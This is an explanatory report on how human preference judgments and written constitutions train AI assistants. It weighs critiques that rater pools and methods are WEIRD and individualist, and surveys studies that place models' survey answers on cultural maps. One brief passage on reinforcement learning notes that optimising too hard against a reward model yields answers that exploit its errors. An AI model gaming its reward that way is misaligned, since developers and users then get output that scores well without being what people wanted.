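# Individualist assumptions in preference-based AI alignment and its WEIRD data sources

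## How human judgments train a language model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, and much of that training relies on human judgments. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person chooses, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. This procedure, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want.

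Critics make two objections to this practice, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the texts and opinions used in training come mostly from WEIRD societies, psychologists' term for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ones. The second is that the method collects opinions from people one at a time, as though everyone decided what they want in private, and so misdescribes people whose wants take shape within a family, a role or a community.

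A woman is offered a good job abroad, but her parents expect her to stay near them. She asks an AI assistant what she should do. One plausible answer is that she should take the job if she wants it, because the career is hers and her parents will probably come to accept it. Another is that she should talk it through with her parents first and reply to the employer once the family has reached a view. Real answers would be longer and would probably touch on both considerations, but one would still come first. Neither answer could be shown to be wrong by checking facts.

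### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts it to get better at predicting what comes next. The model learns a great deal this way, including how people write about jobs, parents and emigration, but it does not learn the habit of answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model straight out of pretraining, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.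 Given the woman's question, a model straight out of pretraining might well continue with a second letter to the same advice column.

The next step trains the model to answer requests in conversation. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model only on these pairs, using the same next-word prediction as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that Lambert treats as canonical. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage, most of them written by the contractors. A contractor given the job-abroad question would have had to write a reply from scratch. He could have made it as conditional as he liked, such as "Go if they can manage without you, stay if your father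 is ill," and the model would have been trained to imitate it.

### What a rater does

Writing good answers takes time and skill, but people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either. Lambert gives this as the main reason for collecting comparisons in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book. He adds that developers use preferences when a question has no correct answer, as with the woman's question. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a technical survey, describes the standard task, in which human annotators choose one of two answers that a language model has generated for the same query. Papers call these people annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. This report calls them all raters, and calls a rater's choice between two answers a pairwise judgment.

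Companies collect these judgments in different ways. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the process at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Raters chatted with the model about any task that could be done in text. At each turn the model gave two responses, and the rater picked the more helpful and honest one, which continued the conversation. In a separate exercise, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant, hoping that a variety of intuitions would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked set of judgments. Raters could also show how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers threw out the weakest preferences and counted all the others as equal votes,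 with no ties. If one rater moderately preferred "take the job if you want it" and another strongly preferred "settle it with your parents first", their votes would have cancelled out.

OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each request, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. The raters had not written the requests, so they had to guess what the writers wanted, and they could not see where the answers would be used. While the training data were being gathered, the instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues reversed that priority and offered a rule for borderline cases: "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" trying to help with the task. The rule covered only close calls, so it is limited evidence, but it shows that the designers took a good judgment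 to be a report of what the rater would like to receive as the customer.

A rater given the job-abroad question reads the woman's message and the two answers. He then rates the answers on a scale that depends on the company. It may have five points, with "about the same" in the middle, or eight points, which forces him to lean one way. He cannot ask the woman how she would feel about the job if her parents gave their blessing, and he has no box where he can write that the better answer depends on that. Quite possibly nobody else will judge the same pair. In the OpenAI project, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money.

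It is harder to know what shapes a rater's choice. Lambert asks whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and leaves the question open. Outsiders can seldom check, because companies rarely release the instructions. Where the instructions offer no guidance on daughters and parents, the rater presumably relies on his own sense of what daughters owe their parents. Users also supply judgments: ChatGPT has shown them two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Here the person judging may be the daughter herself, who doesn't have to guess what she meant, but her parents still take no part in the judgment.

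### From clicks to behaviour

The raters' choices cover only the answers they saw, but the assistant will write millions of others. The developer therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a copy of the language model, retrained to take a request and an answer and return a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would be more likely to choose. A statistical method from 1952 converts the raters' choices between answers into scores. The OpenAI version received only the request and the answer, with no information about where a rater lived or how he thought families should work. Raters who disagreed about the job abroad were therefore all training the model to give a single set of scores.

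Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant itself. The language model writes answers to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this step; Ouyang and colleagues used some 31,000 customer prompts without any human labels. They also added a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human opinion, and optimizing too hard for its scores produces answers that exploit its errors. The cycle can repeat. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had raters compare answers from newly trained models about once a week, then trained again with the new comparisons.

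If "take the job if you want it" tends to score higher, the assistant will lean toward that advice when the woman asks. It will presumably give similar advice to a son whose family wants him to take over the shop, even though no rater judged that question. Lambert's account of why the method works supports this guess. In that account, the model learns what makes whole responses better or worse, and this carries over to new subjects more readily than imitating examples does.

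Besides using RLHF, developers now train models by reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, such as those in mathematics and coding. Lambert notes that this newer method is taking a growing share of the computing power. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference pairs. Neither change makes much difference to the woman's question. No program can check whether she ought to go, so the assistant's manner on questions like hers still depends on somebody's preferences or on written rules.

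### Written principles and AI judges

The rules were introduced partly because human raters are slow and expensive, and partly because judging harmful output means reading a lot of it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), another paper from Anthropic, replaced human judgments about harm with a short list of about ten principles, called a constitution. In the first phase, the researchers gave the model a request meant to draw out something harmful, then prompted it to criticise its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then explains in its revision that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers trained the model on these revisions. In the second phase, the model generated two answers to a request, and a model, instead of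 a human rater, picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these AI judgments about harm with human judgments about helpfulness to train a single reward model, which they then used for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Raters therefore still did some of the work. Bai and colleagues also admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. They thought a wider group should eventually rewrite the principles and adapt them to the places where a model is used.

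Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) lists the principles then used, one at a time, to train its commercial assistant. A principle based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights favours the response most respectful of everyone's "privacy, independence, reputation, family, property rights" and rights of association. This does not settle the question of the job abroad, because independence supports one answer and family arguably supports the other, and the judging model still has to choose. Four more principles favour the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience, or to people from a less industrialized, rich or capitalistic nation or culture. These principles take more people's reactions into account, but they do not specify what the woman wants or how her parents bear on it.

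In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long prose document that gives reasons as well as rules, and it treats this constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Claude now uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations, answers that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses. An AI system can thus do the work of both the people who write examples and the people who rate responses. People still influence the training because they draft the constitution, and because the model that ranks responses was itself trained on human text and earlier human judgments.

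### The sampling claim and the structural claim

The sampling claim is that developers have asked the wrong mix of people. It can apply to any of the steps, since people wrote the web pages, the example answers and the constitution, and people rated the responses. Ouyang and colleagues raised this concern about their own work, writing that their method matched the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than to "human values". In the case of the job abroad, the claim would be that too few raters came from places where a daughter is expected to consult her parents, so "take the job if you want it" got more votes than a representative sample of humanity would have given it. The claim holds only if the raters are unrepresentative and the people left out judge differently, and both are empirical questions. If both are true, the remedies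 are fairly clear. Developers could recruit more widely, give more weight to the groups an answer affects, or, as Ouyang and colleagues also suggested, train models that can follow the preferences of different groups.

The structural claim is that asking people one at a time and in private misses how some people's wants depend on the feelings of others. Suppose the woman would be delighted to go if her parents were pleased for her, but would not want the job at all if they were not. What she wants is unsettled until she knows how they feel, so they are not simply an obstacle to a wish she already has, and they may be waiting to see how much the job means to her. If asked alone which answer she prefers, she could still click on one, but the click would not record that what she wants depends on how her parents feel.

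If a company recruited raters in exact proportion to the world's population, the sampling claim would no longer apply to the ratings. Each rater would still sit alone and pick an answer for a stranger, though "settle it with your parents first" might now win. The data would show that more people favour that answer, but not that this woman's own wish to go rises and falls with her parents' feelings, which is what makes it good advice for her. A company could instead bring whole families together in one Californian suburb, have them discuss each pair of answers and record what they agreed on. That would partly address the structural claim but leave the sampling claim as strong as before.

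The sampling claim and the structural claim therefore need different evidence. A survey finding that assistants answer like Americans would support the sampling claim but would be very little evidence for or against the structural one. An obvious objection to the structural claim is that a rater is free to think of her parents before she clicks, which already brings them into her judgment. To answer this objection, a critic has to show that information is lost when she turns her judgment into a click, or when the clicks are turned into a score.

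## The critique of WEIRD samples in psychology

The acronym WEIRD began as a criticism of psychology. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) criticized psychologists for running most of their experiments on undergraduates and habitually reporting the results as facts about "people". Critics of AI training have since borrowed the label, and often the argument too, so this section explains the original argument and its weaknesses.

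### Who the subjects were

The argument starts from psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's *The neglected 95%* (2008), which recorded who wrote the articles in six leading journals of the American Psychological Association and whom they had studied. For 2003 to 2007, as Henrich and colleagues report his figures, 68% of the subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries (North America, Europe, Australia and Israel). Those countries hold about 12% of the world's people. Among first authors, 73% worked at American universities and 99% at Western ones.

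The American samples were also unrepresentative of Americans. In the main journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses, as did 80% of the samples from other countries. Henrich and colleagues calculate that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be in a study as a random person from outside the West.

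A narrow sample causes little harm unless researchers generalize from it. Henrich and colleagues argue that psychologists did this routinely, writing that "people" show some bias while reporting only the participants' age and sex. They accept that such generalizations would be reasonable if researchers already had good evidence that populations hardly differ in the trait being studied, or if the sample were near the middle of the human range, so that a conclusion about everyone would be at least roughly right. They spend most of the paper arguing that neither condition can be taken for granted.

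### Subjects at the edge of the range

Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments run in several populations. They compared industrialized with small-scale societies, then Western with non-Western industrialized ones, then Americans with other Westerners, and then university-educated Americans with other Americans.

Their perceptual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which most Western viewers see a line with outward-opening fins as longer than an equal line ending in arrowheads. In the 1960s Segall, Campbell and Herskovits showed the figure to people in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale, and varied the lines until each person judged them equal. American undergraduates needed the shorter-looking line to be about a fifth longer. For San foragers of the Kalahari the correction was indistinguishable from zero, so they did not see the illusion. The undergraduates differed significantly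 from every other society, while many of the others did not differ among themselves. Segall's team suspected that growing up among carpentered corners makes people see the illusion. The finding rests on one project published in 1966, which is thin support for a claim about basic vision. Another illusion in the same project, the Perspective Drawing illusion, varied little from place to place.

The economic example is the Ultimatum Game. One player receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous partner, who can accept or refuse and leave both with nothing. A partner who cared only about money would take any offer. Students in the United States, Europe and Asia typically offer 40% to 50%, and often refuse offers below about 30%. Some theorists had seen this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. Researchers then ran this and related games in 23 small-scale societies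 of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest societies, people made low offers and their partners accepted them. In the Dictator Game, where the partner cannot refuse, American adults made the highest average offer of the 15 societies in the second round of the project, nearly double that of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who forage and garden in the Bolivian Amazon.

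Henrich and colleagues imagine a discipline of Tsimane economists who study only Tsimane subjects. These economists would find that self-interest alone predicts behaviour well, and would have no reason to suspect a problem. In the paper's data, the Tsimane and Americans fall at opposite ends of the human range and are about equally atypical of the species.

One Dictator Game result fits the acronym poorly. American freshmen gave 32% of the stake and adults in Missouri gave 47%, so the students, who supply most of psychology's data, are closer to the foragers than older Americans are. On other traits, including individualism, college-educated Americans are more extreme than other Americans. The paper also reports that Westerners differ from other industrialized populations in how much they value choosing for themselves, and in describing themselves by their traits more than by their roles.

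Henrich and colleagues still think that people have much in common. They list findings that hold across very different societies, including the perception of colours and the recognition of basic facial expressions, and they expect the full list to be long. But they argue that nobody can tell in advance which findings belong on it, and that researchers' intuitions about this have a poor record. They make an exception for studies of whether something can occur in human beings at all, for which any group of people will do.

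### Two early objections

One worry is that "The Weirdest People in the World?" selected cases that suited its argument. The paper responds that it chose phenomena that psychologists had assumed were universal and that had been tested in varied populations, but it acknowledges that most phenomena lack comparative data. So although WEIRD subjects are often outliers on the phenomena that researchers have compared, nobody knows how often they would be outliers across psychology as a whole.

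Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that the imbalance in recruitment does serious harm but question what the economic games measure. People in different places may play an unfamiliar game with a stranger's money differently because they interpret the situation differently, even if their underlying psychology is similar. Henrich and colleagues answer the general worry about method by noting that the same methods find similarities in other domains. This is a fair reply to someone who distrusts all cross-cultural experiments, but a weaker one to Baumard and Sperber, since people could agree about colours and still disagree about what an offer of money means. Henrich and colleagues also suspect that the games pick up local norms for dealing with money and strangers, which is close to what their critics propose.

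### *Many Labs 2* and the two-box problem

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018) posed a larger challenge to the critique. It reran 28 published psychological findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, and 15 of the 28 replicated by the usual statistical criterion. Results varied more with the effect being tested than with who took part or where. In an exploratory analysis, the team found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. After correction for the number of tests, 3 of the 28 effects differed between the two groups. Some press and social-media discussion concluded that the WEIRD problem was overblown.

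The problem is that the team scored each country on each of the five letters, combined the scores and split the countries at the average. Gervais (2021), in *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory*, objects that the acronym was only meant as a reminder to think about human diversity. Some of the results do look strange. The American University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, counted as neither rich nor highly educated, and Chile was grouped with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay. Henrich and colleagues warned in 2010 that their comparisons did not describe a single scale, but their use of "WEIRD people" throughout did little to discourage readers from treating the label as a category.

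### Measuring cultural distance

Researchers can measure the cultural distance between any two countries instead of sorting countries into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, did this with a statistic that population geneticists use to measure how much two populations differ in how common each variant of a gene is. They treated survey questions as genes and answers as variants.

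For a single question, the distance between two countries is (T − W) / T, where T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries pooled together give different answers, and W is the chance that two people from the same country do. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of equal size say yes to a yes-or-no question about duty to parents. Two people from the pool disagree 50% of the time and two from the same country 48% of the time, so the distance is 0.04. If the split is 75% against 25%, the distance is 0.25. It reaches 1 only when everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no.

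Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged this figure over many questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of nationally representative samples, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. They kept questions about values, beliefs and behaviour that people could plausibly learn from one another, and dropped demographic ones. They merged most graded answers into positive and negative, with a middle category where the survey offered one, because people in some countries choose "strongly agree" more readily than people in others. The resulting scale measures whether people take opposite sides on a question, but not how strongly they feel.

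The team took the United States as the reference point because American samples dominate psychology, then built a second scale from China. Some of the values are these:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Zambia | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
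| China | 0.150 | n/a |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Canada is the closest country to the United States in the data and Egypt the farthest. The distances rank countries, but a distance of 0.2 does not mean twice as different as 0.1. They also don't show the direction in which countries differ. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States (0.115 and 0.102), but the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between the United States and Egypt. The ranking doesn't follow the WEIRD criteria either, since Norway is Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic but is farther from the United States than Zambia or India.

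Variation within countries can be as large as variation between them. The average distance between regions is 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. Two Indian regions are therefore farther apart on average than India and the United States, so knowing that someone is Indian is a rough guide to what they think. Some of the regional samples may be as small as 100 people, though.

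The China scale also raises doubt about the claim that WEIRD people are outliers. A country's distance from the United States correlates with many of the traits that psychologists measure, including individualism, which is lower in countries farther away (−0.51). Distance from China has almost no relation to individualism (−0.02), but it is strongly related to long-term orientation, a readiness to plan for a changing future, on which China is the unusual country. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Americans may be extreme, or Western researchers may have measured the traits that struck them as different abroad. Their data cannot show how much each contributes. If the second explains much of the pattern, psychologists working from China would have identified different outliers.

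### A second look at *Many Labs 2*

Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, reanalysed the replication data using other measures of culture. The team includes Henrich, Heine, Norenzayan and Muthukrishna, so it had a stake in the outcome. They point out that 39% of the participants were in the United States, and that the samples elsewhere came from universities and an online work platform, where people tend to be better off and better educated than their neighbours. A study recruited this way would miss the more than 700 million adults who have never been to school. Simulations showed that the design had little power to detect cultural differences even where they existed. Half the original effects had also failed to replicate, and an effect that is absent everywhere cannot vary between cultures.

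Their own reanalysis made the cultural differences slightly larger but did not substantially change the 2018 conclusion, which is notable coming from this team. *Many Labs 2* remains decent evidence that students and online workers in different countries respond alike on these particular tasks, but it is poor evidence about anyone else.

### Whether the samples have changed

In *The neglected 95% revisited*, Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) repeated Arnett's earlier count using data from 2014 to 2018. They found that the American share of authors and samples in the same six journals had fallen from about 70% to a little over 60%. Most of the difference went to other English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Africa, Asia, Latin America and the rest of what they call the majority world supplied 4% to 5%.

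Henrich was gloomier. He told the magazine Undark that there was more enthusiasm for varied samples but that the latest numbers showed no shift in diversity, and InSight+, an Australian medical news site, repeated his remarks in 2022. The two accounts mostly fit together. Psychology became less American without becoming much less Western, since only 4% of subjects had come from outside the West in the first count.

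### From experimental subjects to training data

The critique of WEIRD samples applies less directly to the text used in pretraining AI models than it may seem. Psychologists recruit subjects to learn about a larger group, so a sample that misrepresents the group defeats the purpose. Developers collect web text because it is plentiful and a model can learn language from it, not to represent humanity. The text also contains far more than its writers' own opinions. A body of text written mostly by Americans will include immigrant memoirs, translated novels and arguments on both sides about leaving one's parents. Which of these an assistant echoes depends on its later training as well as on their proportions in the text.

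Even in psychology, knowing that 96% of subjects were Western did not reveal whether or how results would differ elsewhere. Researchers had to test other populations to learn that the Hadza would offer less money than Americans, and that people everywhere would recognize the same basic expressions. Similarly, a corpus full of American writing makes it unsurprising if an assistant tells the woman with the job offer to follow her own wishes, but it does not show that the assistant will, or that the corpus would be the reason.

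Raters are closer to being a sample, and Henrich's question, "Which people?", applies directly to them, as does the exemption for studies of what is possible. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors were enough to show that a model can learn from pairwise judgments, but far too few to show what humans prefer, which is a reason to be careful with the word "human" in "human feedback".

Whether assistants lean toward WEIRD answers is a separate question. Researchers can test this much as they took the Ultimatum Game to Tanzania, by asking a model survey questions that people in many countries have already answered and seeing whose answers are closest to the model's.

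## Which populations language models answer like

The questionnaire researchers most often give language models is the World Values Survey, the source of the cultural distances in the last section. Its interviewers ask people in countries such as Pakistan and the Netherlands how important God is in their lives, or whether divorce can ever be justified, and record each answer as a number. Researchers give the model the same questions and answer options, then compare its answers with the national averages.

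### What resemblance measures

Some studies measure resemblance as the correlation between a model's answers and a country's average answers, and others as the distance between them. The two measures can favor different countries. Suppose a model rates how justifiable three acts are on a ten-point scale, and gives divorce 9, cheating on taxes 3 and euthanasia 7. The averages are 7, 1 and 5 in country A, and 8, 4 and 8 in country B. The model's correlation with A is 1, because it ranks and spaces the acts exactly as A does, but it rates every act two points higher. The model matches B less well by correlation, at about 0.94, but better by distance, because each of its ratings is only one point from B's.

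Averages also hide how people divide, so some researchers compare the full spread of answers. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that answers must move to turn one spread into another. For example, half a country might pick option 1 on a four-option question and half option 2, while the model always picks option 2. Half the answers must then move one step, so the distance is 0.5. Dividing by the largest possible distance, three steps, gives 0.17.

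None of these figures shows that a model shares a population's values. When a Dutch man says that divorce is always justifiable, his answer is usually connected to other things about him, such as how he reacted to his sister's divorce. A model's answer shows how it responds to that question in that form, and researchers have to check whether the answer is connected to anything else the model does. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, use a modest definition, in which a model believes something insofar as treating it as a believer helps to predict its behaviour. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* is more sceptical, noting that models learn from a skewed mixture of writers with different outlooks, which gives little reason to expect a model to have a single coherent outlook.

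### *Which Humans?*

Most later work starts from *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue, Joseph Henrich and others. The paper compares an OpenAI model's answers with those people gave in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022, mostly as face-to-face interviews in people's homes. After cleaning, the survey data covered 94,278 people in 65 nations. The researchers sampled 1,000 model answers to each question, about as many as a national sample would supply, and compared 262 variables. The main text identifies the model only as "GPT", without a version.

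The researchers calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked each nation's averages across all the variables, then compared those figures with the nation's cultural distance from the United States, which Muthukrishna and colleagues had published for 49 of the nations. GPT's answers tended to resemble a nation's less the farther it was culturally from the United States. The correlation was -.70, which means that cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (r² ≈ 0.49).

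That number is a less independent test than it may appear, because the distance scale comes from earlier waves of the same survey and measures each nation's distance from the United States. If GPT answers roughly as Americans do, its resemblance to other nations will fall almost automatically as that distance grows. The comparison with outside data is more informative. Resemblance to GPT correlated at .85 with a nation's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, at .85 with the logarithm of income per head, and at .69 with the share of people online.

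Across all the variables combined, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group including Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The result for Uruguay fits poorly with the idea that GPT resembles WEIRD countries, since *Many Labs 2* had counted Uruguay as less WEIRD.

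Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was an outlier among human populations, and that its nearest neighbours were WEIRD. They condensed the variables into a smaller set of composite dimensions, ordered by how much of the variation each one captures. On the first two, which together capture 34.3% of the variation, GPT was close to the WEIRD countries. On the third and fourth, it was separate from all the nations.

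They also tried two tasks that do not ask for opinions. In the triad task, people see three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and choose the two that go together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. WEIRD people tend to pair items by category, and others more often pair them by relationship. The researchers gave GPT 20 such triads 1,100 times and compared the results with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human answers came from visitors to a research website, yourmorals.org, who are probably better educated than others in their countries. The gap between GPT and most of humanity may therefore be wider than the study found.

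The other task comes from research on how people see themselves, in which psychologists ask people to complete sentences that begin "I am…". WEIRD people tend to name personal traits and activities, while people elsewhere more often name roles and family ties. Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might choose to identify themselves, rather than to describe itself. GPT's lists focused on personal characteristics, much as WEIRD respondents' answers do.

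This result concerns GPT's picture of other people, which could simply be wrong, like a bad guess about average height. The comparison is also loose, since the human participants described themselves and GPT described a stranger. The request's mention of how a person may "choose" to identify may have encouraged answers about traits more than family ties. Still, an assistant with that picture of the average person would have trouble guessing that the woman with the job offer might describe herself first as a daughter.

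### A map of countries with GPT on it

Tao and colleagues (2024, *PNAS Nexus*) used fewer questions and a simpler display, placing OpenAI's models on a cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised for countries. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority and national pride, up to secular ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, trust and a say in public life. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes capture about 71% of the variance between societies.

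Ten survey measures determine a country's position on the map: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, national pride, an autonomy index, and an index of "post-materialist" priorities (roughly, free expression over order and stable prices). EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* reproduces the resulting map, which shows 107 countries and territories and five models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) summarizes the result by saying that the models consistently cluster near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

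Tao and colleagues also prompted the model to answer as someone from a named country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that this brought the answers closer to those of people in some countries, but failed for others or made the mismatch worse. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models as resembling the same Western countries whatever context the prompt specified, which is too strong if the match improved for some countries.

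Qi and colleagues measured the gain from naming a country in the prompt on another model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, using 47 questions about social values and data from 64 countries and territories. Compared with asking the model to answer as an average person in an unspecified country, naming the country improved the fit slightly on average. It also weakened the model's tilt toward rich and Western countries but did not eliminate it. Researchers have since tried other prompts and further training on local data, which are discussed later with the remedies.

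### Asking in other languages

Most of these tests were in English, and a model that answers like an American in English might answer like an Egyptian in Arabic. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They put questions from international surveys to a model that the company had trained with a constitution. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and in some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily make the answers most similar to those of people who speak that language.

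Three years later, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) ran a larger version of the test in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini 13 questions about how far an act can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each question ten times in every language that the surveys had used in a country, then weighted the languages by their share of the interviews. Nigeria's score, for example, is about 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

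The language changed the answers but didn't reliably bring them closer to local opinion. The fit was best for English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also understated how much opinion varies around the world, mostly by narrowing the gap between WEIRD countries and the rest.

Whether the model answered like a Westerner depended on the subject. It did so only on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where its answers in all languages clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. (The paper is inconsistent about how these answers differ from those of non-WEIRD publics. It describes the model as more restrictive than they are, but also reports that WEIRD publics, whose range the model occupies, are more accepting.) On bribery, fare-dodging, benefit fraud and tax evasion, the model condemned nearly everything in nearly every language, and was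 stricter than most publics. On political violence, it was more permissive than people generally are, and its answers varied more between countries than theirs do.

### Models of 2026

GPT-4o-mini and most of the models in the academic studies date from 2024. In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that every model but one fell in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were farther toward self-expression than Sweden, the most extreme country. No model came near the countries of Africa or Latin America.

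The models varied more on the vertical axis. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that DeepSeek's model was the most secular and that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. xAI's Grok was the exception. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) describes the magazine's chart as showing Grok high on freedom but less secular than nearly all countries. *The Economist* asked its questions in English, so its test has the same main limitation as the earlier ones.

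Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are close to the current frontier. The other six were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used two psychology questionnaires instead of the World Values Survey. One, which 5,171 adults had already completed, measures how good, safe, enticing and alive a person thinks the world is. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four measures and differed from one another less than people do. Claude Opus 5 was closest to the human average on most of them.

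The other questionnaire, with 42 questions about human nature, morality and society, is more relevant to individualism. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed collectivism. This difference is suggestive, but nobody has collected enough human answers to the questionnaire to allow a comparison. Most Germans or most Indonesians might also decline to endorse collectivism. All eight models described people as equal and interdependent, so not endorsing collectivism did not commit the other six to the view that people are self-sufficient.

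### Unstable answers

A model has no fixed position on a cultural map if its answers change with the order of the options. Khan and colleagues tested whether this happens with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, each with four graded options and human answers from 15 countries. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either a bare number or the full text of the chosen option.

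These changes carry no meaning, but they shifted the answers of all five models. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 15 countries' averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, and formatting changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. One step on a four-option question is 0.33 on this scale, so a model's shift would exceed 0.114 if it moved one step in the same direction on just over a third of the questions. This undermines any claim that a model is, for example, closer to Germany than to France. But the comparison is a little unfair to models, because people's answers also shift with the order and wording of options. Khan and colleagues compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts that the same changes produce in people.

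Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question. These show how much GPT's replies to a given wording vary by chance, but not how a different wording would have changed them.

Nguyen and Ahmad set out to separate the two kinds of noise. They ran the ten questions of Tao and colleagues' map on 12 models, most of them small. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

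(S + P) / M

S is how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same prompt ten times, P is how much they vary across 30 rewordings of the instructions, and M is how much the models' average answers differ from one another, all measured as standard deviations. If S is 0.3 points, P is 0.9 and M is 1.0, the ratio (S + P)/M is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the differences between models.

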